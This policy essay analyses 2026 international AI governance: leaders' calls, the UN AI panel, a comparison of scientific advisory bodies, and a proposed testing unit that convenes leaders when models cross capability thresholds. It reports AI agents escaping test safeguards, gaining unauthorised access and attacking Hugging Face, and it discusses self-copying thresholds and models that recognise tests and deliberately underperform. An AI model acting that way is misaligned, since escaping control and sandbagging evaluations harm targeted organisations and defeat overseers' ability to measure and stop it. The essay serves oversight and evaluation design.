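The scientific reports alone probably don't explain the surge. The Safety Report appeared shortly before both the Paris and the New Delhi summits, and leaders at both paid more attention to opportunity. The UN panel reported in July 2026, just before the surge, but neither the Støre–Stubb Call nor the Paris Call cites either report.

Kirton credits two shocks. One was the release of Mythos, the Anthropic model that found serious software flaws and, he thinks, showed leaders how vulnerable their own systems were. The other was the American decision to cut off foreign access just before Evian. His explanation fits the timing, and the G7's request to its cyber experts refers directly to recent frontier models. But Kirton wrote the day before the leaders' lunch and quotes none of them, so his description of their shock is an inference. He also attributes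 the cut-off to an executive order, while Bitter describes an order to Anthropic alone.

There is better evidence that the security incidents prompted leaders to act. Støre, Stubb and the other signatories explained their decision by citing first AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and then warnings from scientists and executives. Albanese signed the Call two days before he disclosed the breach of an Australian database. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents look like focusing events, because they strengthened a concern that governments had already put in writing at Bletchley.

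The panel probably helped leaders interpret the incidents. As the General Assembly opened, it published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". A report that had little effect on its own may have become much more useful once there was an incident to explain.

Personal contacts help to explain who signed. Eleven of the 20 countries on the Call's launch list are in Europe, including four of the five Nordic countries. This would fit with Støre and Stubb having started with colleagues they knew well, though European governments also tend to favour regulation. Macron had unusual convening power in 2026 because France held both the G7 presidency and, in September, the presidency of the Security Council. His government organised the Evian lunch, the Council meeting and the Paris Call. If another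 country had held these presidencies, the same incidents might have led to fewer meetings.

Most likely, new capabilities and security incidents made the danger hard to ignore, scientists helped explain it, and a few leaders responded by convening meetings. These causes are hard to separate, partly because a more capable model is also more likely to cause a serious incident. Nobody has published a count of speeches that uses the same method for every year, so it is unclear how much of the rise came before Mythos.

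### Executives with something to gain

Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September, apparently against their own commercial interest. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted development to continue at full speed.

But a warning can help the company that gives it. It may impress investors, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Safety rules that a large company already follows may be expensive for a smaller rival. An agreed slowdown would also let a company slow down without falling behind its rivals. The executives may still have been sincere, but a leader should ask for evidence that the companies don't control.

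The briefings to the Security Council show how these interests can mix with good advice. Amodei used part of his briefing to describe a biological discovery by Anthropic that might help with gene therapy. Delangue wanted wider use of open-source AI, which his company's business depends on, and warned against making decisions out of fear. Altman wanted common standards for frontier AI, which OpenAI would presumably help write.

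All four briefers nevertheless wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). They included an academic scientist, the head of the company whose agents had carried out the July attack, and the head of the company those agents had attacked. Because their interests differ so much, their agreement is more credible than any one of their speeches. But reporting incidents is much less of a burden on companies than delaying a release, so support for reporting is weak evidence that the companies would accept stricter rules.

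Companies have also been more willing to sign general principles than specific ones. Google stayed out of the Paris Call but accepted the Dumfries House Principles in early December, as did Nvidia. These ten principles for "human-centred" AI followed a meeting King Charles III called in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them. In late September, American technology executives had agreed on a voluntary safety code at a meeting with Trump.

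### What is binding, funded or scheduled

None of the declarations from these meetings can force a company to delay a model. The table sorts the main results and proposals by how firm they were in early December 2026.

| Status | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Binding | No limits on frontier AI from any of these meetings; binding rules come from domestic law, such as the European Union's AI Act |
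| Funded | Part of the UN panel's work; programmes in G7 countries to reduce their dependence on American technology |
| Scheduled | G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026; UN dialogue on AI in New York in May 2027; the panel's full report and the next AI summit, in Switzerland, both in 2027 |
| None of these | The institution in the Støre–Stubb Call; the shared store of test results in the Paris Call; Guterres's framework and his proposed fund for poorer countries; Bridgetown's regional pools of chips |

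The founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization comes closest to a treaty among the year's results. But Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to share innovation, and its members have not agreed to restrict any model. Most of the money also goes to building AI. Bitter estimates that G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars to technological independence.

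Governments often keep voluntary promises. Kirton calculates that G7 members have complied with 92% of their earlier AI commitments on average, compared with 78% for all subjects. However, the 92% figure is based on only four of the 57 AI commitments that leaders made between 2018 and 2024. Governments also find it easier to keep promises that require very little of them. Among the four, a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" scored 100%, while a 2018 promise to help retrain workers scored 75%.

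The Paris Call will be a better test because outsiders can check some of its commitments. By the end of 2027 they should be able to see whether its signatories have published evaluation results in a common format and whether governments have opened channels for whistleblowers. It will be harder to tell whether a company can shut down a model that has escaped from a test, unless independent evaluators are allowed to test this.

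Guterres's target for a framework is November 2027, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, and governments had not chosen his successor when he set the target. He said he would advise his successor that controlling AI is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". The New York dialogue in May is the obvious place to work on the framework, but it has no power to adopt one.

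## Design choices that build or weaken authority

The table compares nine bodies. Its last column gives the strongest response on record from leaders or their governments.

| Body | Created by | Reports to | Who picks the experts | Who approves the text | Own evidence | Speed | Highest attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO emergency alarms | Governments, by treaty | Member states | Director-general | Director-general | Some, but depends on states' reports | Days to weeks | Some leaders changed policy at once (COVID-19) |
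| Pugwash | Scientists | Nobody | Small committee; the state in communist countries | Participants | No | Days, once a conference meets | Probably helped change Soviet policy on missile defence |
| Mirror-life group | Scientists | Nobody | The group itself | Authors | No | As soon as the authors agree | No known statement by a leader |
| IAEA | Governments, by treaty | Board of Governors, then the Security Council | Director general hires staff | Director general for reports; Board for findings | Yes | Weeks to years | Security Council sanctions |
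| Ozone panels | Governments, by treaty | Treaty members | Panel heads, partly from governments' nominations | Authors | Mostly reviews | Every four years, plus extra reports | Tighter binding cuts |
| IPCC | Governments | Member governments | Scientists elected by governments | Governments and authors, line by line | No | Five to eight years; special reports in under three | Climate treaty; British net-zero law |
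| Financial Stability Board | G20 leaders | G20 | Member authorities | Members, by consensus | Yes, through national supervisors | Weeks | Leaders asked for bank rules and governments adopted them |
| AI Safety Report | Bletchley countries; Britain commissioned it | Nobody formally | Chair; governments nominate advisers | Chair and writers | No | Yearly, plus updates | Presented at leaders' summits |
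| UN AI panel | UN General Assembly | General Assembly and Global Dialogue | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | Panel members | No | Yearly, plus briefs within about two months | Briefed the Security Council |

Pugwash is the only body compared here that probably changed a national policy without reporting to any government, and its members had their own access to Soviet leaders. The comparison puts newer bodies at a disadvantage, since the UN AI panel has existed for less than a year.

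### Membership and control of the text

A government finds it harder to dismiss a report as a rival's work if its own experts could take part. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN AI panel, therefore allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

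These rules did not satisfy the United States. Its delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The UN's *FAQ* lists the selection criteria but does not explain why these 40 people were chosen over the other applicants, which makes the complaint hard to answer.

An institution's decision rule may affect its speed more than the number of members does, though broad membership has a reputation for being slow. The General Assembly was able to appoint the AI panel over American opposition because it could vote. The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many members but needs consensus, and it still has no scientific panel.

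Small groups can act faster. The Financial Stability Board's 24 member countries and jurisdictions agreed on expensive bank rules, though most of the world's countries had no vote on them. Ho and colleagues suggest that frontier AI states or like-minded governments might deal with urgent risks first, but warn that other countries may be harder to recruit later. They suggest that broad membership matters more for lasting agreement.

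A report is harder to dispute when governments have approved its text. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that climate negotiators are not supposed to reopen an IPCC summary once governments have endorsed it. Approval does not prevent every dispute, as the 2018 quarrel over "welcoming" the report on 1.5°C showed. The approval process also causes delay and removes some true but awkward sentences.

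The ozone panels have authority without government approval of their reports because governments choose many of the questions and must regularly reassess the treaty's controls. Governments don't approve the two AI reports, and the audience for them doesn't have to decide anything. If governments want to leave authors in control of the text, requiring the Global Dialogue to respond would probably help more than a better report.

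*A road map for global environmental assessments* (Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues, 2017) argues that well-designed global assessments have more potential for legitimacy and government support than the alternatives. One co-author, Robert Watson, led the early ozone assessments and later chaired the IPCC, so the judgement is informed but not disinterested.

### Evidence and timing

A body that gathers its own evidence can contradict a government on facts, as the IAEA did over North Korea's plutonium. The UN AI panel, by contrast, has to rely on what companies publish or agree to share. Inspections only work if governments allow access, and Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of most of its sites since the 2025 war. Ozone scientists didn't need access to China to detect banned emissions there, because they could measure them from abroad.

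A safety reporting channel is cheaper than inspection and could bring out facts that nobody has published, though a lack of reports would be poor evidence of safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom pointed to the reporting system that NASA runs for aviation. It gives companies and staff a neutral place to report safety problems if they are reluctant to go to a regulator. The participants also wanted legal protection for anyone who discloses an AI danger before a fix exists.

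A fixed publication schedule keeps a subject on the agenda without anyone having to decide that the danger is serious enough for a warning. An alarm can reach leaders while they can still choose what to do, but each false alarm makes the next one less convincing, as WHO found after declaring H1N1 a pandemic in 2009.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to publish short briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for that brief, is more careful than the panel's July report in defining loss of control, which it describes as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief separates what happened in the incident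 from what might happen with more capable systems, and does not predict a severe loss of control.

In its hurry, the panel issued an unedited version, and the press release included a sweeping claim, based largely on one incident, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Still, a brief on a single event that leaders were already discussing was probably more useful to them than another broad report. Most of the workshop participants similarly thought that reports should be updated in response to new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, without waiting for a scheduled date.

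### Advice, money and corrections

Keeping recommendations out of an assessment protects its evidence from policy disputes. The IAEA's staff can defend their measurements even when the agency's Board makes a disputed decision. The Financial Stability Board can combine assessments and recommendations because the officials who write its recommendations also carry out many of them.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose a middle course in which experts map several policies and their side effects, and governments choose among them. The ozone technology panel worked similarly when it told governments how quickly they could replace each chemical. The UN AI panel could do the same for the question it declined to answer in July, by comparing what would happen if companies, national institutes or an international body tested new models.

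Assessing solutions is difficult because even choosing the options involves political judgement. *Urgent need to move toward solution-orientated environmental assessments* argues that the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart have not developed enough capacity to handle the politics and values involved. Haas (2017) argues in *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments* that the influence of such work depends on its legitimacy. The technology panel's trouble with methyl bromide supports both points, since the growers' experts and their critics could not even agree on which alternatives worked.

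A body with one main funder can start quickly but is easy to close. The International AI Safety Report's secretariat is inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to the report team's press release, so a single British budget decision could end the arrangement. The IPCC survived the loss of American funding because other governments paid more.

Several funders can still share an interest. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that money changed a finding, but the panel's rules make suspicion hard to dispel. The UN General Assembly requires donors' contributions to be public and panel members to keep disclosing their conflicts of interest, but it does not require the UN to publish the members' disclosures. The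 Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate in a review planned for 2027, which gives the panel a reason to avoid offending governments.

Governments that want to delay action can use a body's public corrections against it, as happened when American estimates of ozone loss changed. But the IPCC's slow and scornful response to criticism of its glacier claim did more harm than an early correction would have.

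None of the nine bodies seems to publish a running record of its warnings, its false alarms and the risks it missed. Leaders need one to judge how much a new warning should change their minds. The Financial Stability Board has a good reason to keep its Early Warning Exercise secret, but it could publish old warnings once they can no longer start a bank run.

### Too few cases, and mostly famous ones

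The table's nine bodies are too few to cover the 128 possible combinations of seven design choices with two options each. The sample is also biased, because historians write about institutions that had major effects or failed spectacularly, and few people study panels that went unnoticed. Rabitz argues that explaining why institutions respond to a technology must also involve cases where there was reason to expect a response but none came.

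Other causes could explain much of the pattern. CFCs had cheap substitutes, and the Financial Stability Board got its powers because of a financial crisis. Powerful sponsors also mattered, such as Macron in 2026. Rabitz points out that several causes can operate at once, and that their relative strength depends on the setting. For example, shared norms affect governments more when breaking them brings little material gain.

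Comparing one body's successes with its failures helps, because its design stays roughly the same.

| Body | More success | Less success | What differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | Iran, 2006: sanctions | Syria, 2011: no action | Agreement among the Security Council's permanent members |
| Ozone panels | CFCs | Chemicals used as raw materials | Cost of action and disputes over scope |
| Pugwash | Missile defence, 1972 | Sealed boxes, 1963 | Soviet leaders' own interest in a deal |
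| IPCC | Report on 1.5°C in Britain | The same report in Saudi Arabia | National interests and advisers |

These pairs show that good design is not enough. They are little help in judging how much design contributes, because it hardly varied. Judging that requires comparing different bodies that worked on the same problem. In 1986 the main international source of advice on climate change was a group of six experts, and governments largely ignored it. Governments began negotiating a treaty within months of the IPCC's first report in 1990, although the basic science had changed little. Similarly, the joint ozone assessment of 1985 did more to advance negotiations than the rival national reports before it.

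Other events may partly explain the results in both comparisons, since public concern about the climate rose sharply in 1988 and the ozone hole appeared in the news at a convenient time. But both comparisons suggest that governments pay more attention to an assessment if their own scientists helped to write it, which is plausible. The evidence for the other design choices is weaker.

It is also easy to attribute a leader's actions to the wrong warning. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) appeared five days before Jonas Gahr Støre and Stubb published their Call. The title of this Norwegian news report says that AI warnings had led Støre to telephone abroad, and the report mentions a social media post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Støre remarked that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control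 of their products. The leader behind one of the year's most ambitious proposals was therefore reacting at least partly to company insiders, who had no official mandate.

### What proposals for AI rest on

In an early survey of possible AI institutions, written in 2023, Ho and colleagues wanted a commission on frontier AI to have broad geographic representation at the top, mostly scientists in its working groups, and a clear buffer between experts and policymakers. But they doubted that a politically representative commission could build scientific consensus, partly because there was little research on advanced AI to draw on. They thought less formal panels might respond faster.

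Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's 11 authors, now co-chairs a representative body of this kind, the UN panel. The panel agreed on a report within five months, which is some evidence against the paper's pessimism, but it did so partly by leaving out the disagreement over loss of control. The paper relies on analogies with existing institutions and does not test which of their features made them work.

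Bommasani recommends building scientific consensus at NeurIPS instead, an AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. A working group would run all year, a special track would publish research on points of disagreement, and surveys before and after a public debate would measure researchers' views. These trials would be inexpensive, and the surveys could provide the range of opinion that the UN panel omitted.

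Bommasani's case for NeurIPS rests mainly on the conference's reputation and lessons from the IPCC. Yet Bommasani attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' role in choosing experts and setting the scope, and none of the NeurIPS trials gives governments a role, so researchers could reach a consensus without any leader hearing about it. The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

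The 2026 workshop focused more on who should oversee whom. Jackson and colleagues recommend that no organisation both advise and audit the same AI developer, and that sensitive details go only to trusted technical bodies while the public gets the main findings. Participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body to combine several risk models, but worried about political pressure to play down the danger. They also expected a trade-off between broad participation and effectiveness.

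This is expert opinion from a small group, and nobody can yet check AI risk models against the catastrophes they are meant to help prevent. All three papers also draw on the IPCC, so their agreement partly reflects that shared precedent.

### A meeting triggered by a threshold

The Støre–Stubb Call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, requests an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not define a threshold or explain who would measure it. At present, companies mostly set their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with published policies. The policies METR first studied all used thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article on an expert meeting, notes that even the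 terms have no universally accepted definitions.

Governments could start with a threshold for self-copying. A model would cross it if it could keep copies of itself running for two days on a replica of the internet while defenders tried to remove them. The institution would need a small technical unit, a director and a pool of approved laboratories.

Computing power could be used to decide which models to test. Bommasani notes that it is easy to measure reliably but may be a poor guide to risk, so it should not trigger a leaders' meeting by itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national rules requiring reports on data centre use and an international agency to monitor those rules. The unit could use those reports to learn when a company was training a large model.

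The unit would then choose two laboratories by lot, excluding any that had worked for the developer. The laboratories would need access to the model without its safety filters, before the developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company. The model could stay on the developer's computers, which would reduce the risk of theft.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
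| Test the model | First laboratory | Two weeks | Nobody formally; the director reports any refusal of access |
| Warn officials privately | Director, if the first laboratory finds a crossing | One day | Nobody |
| Repeat the test | Second laboratory | One week | Nobody formally |
| Call leaders to a video meeting | Director, who must act if the second test agrees | Three days | Two-thirds of member governments |
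| Publish a review | Outside experts | 90 days | Nobody |

The director would have no discretion, because an official who can wait will come under pressure to do so. The IAEA's director general has no discretion over inspectors' reports of violations either. The developer's home government could vote against the meeting but could not veto it, as in the Security Council, where permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not the holding of a meeting.

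False alarms would still happen. Suppose each laboratory runs 40 trials of a model and reports that the model has crossed the threshold if it succeeds at least six times. A model with a true success rate of 5% would be wrongly reported about 1.4% of the time. If laboratories tested 30 such models a year against four thresholds with the same error rate, they would produce one or two false alarms a year, and leaders would soon stop paying attention. If a second laboratory had to confirm each result, and its errors were independent, a false alarm would reach leaders about once in 40 years.

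The second test also causes more misses. A single laboratory would miss a model with a true success rate of 25% about 4% of the time, while the two-step procedure would miss it about 8.5% of the time. The higher miss rate is easier to accept because the private warning after the first test would already let officials prepare.

Luck is probably a smaller source of error than problems that would mislead both laboratories, such as a badly designed test or a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may produce only lower estimates of risk, whereas thresholds require cautious upper estimates. The unit should therefore set the trigger well below the level that governments fear. A confirmed escape outside a test should also lead to a meeting, whatever the laboratories found.

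The review would record whether the alarm had been right, and a public list would include misses. If a test produced two false alarms in a row at leaders' level, the unit would suspend it until outside experts had fixed it. Governments could change a threshold between cases but not during one, because otherwise the developer's home country would lobby to raise it.

If a developer refused access, the director would tell officials that the unit could not verify the model's abilities. A refusal lasting 30 days would lead to a leaders' meeting unless two-thirds of governments objected. This would put some pressure on the United States and China, but neither signed the Call at its launch, and without them the unit could not test most frontier models before release.

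The Call's supporters could make testing a condition of selling AI in their countries. Ho and colleagues cite a precedent in aviation, where countries refuse flights from places that lack international certification. A condition on AI sales might persuade companies to submit the models they want to sell, but it would not have covered OpenAI's own testing in July, when the company's agents escaped.
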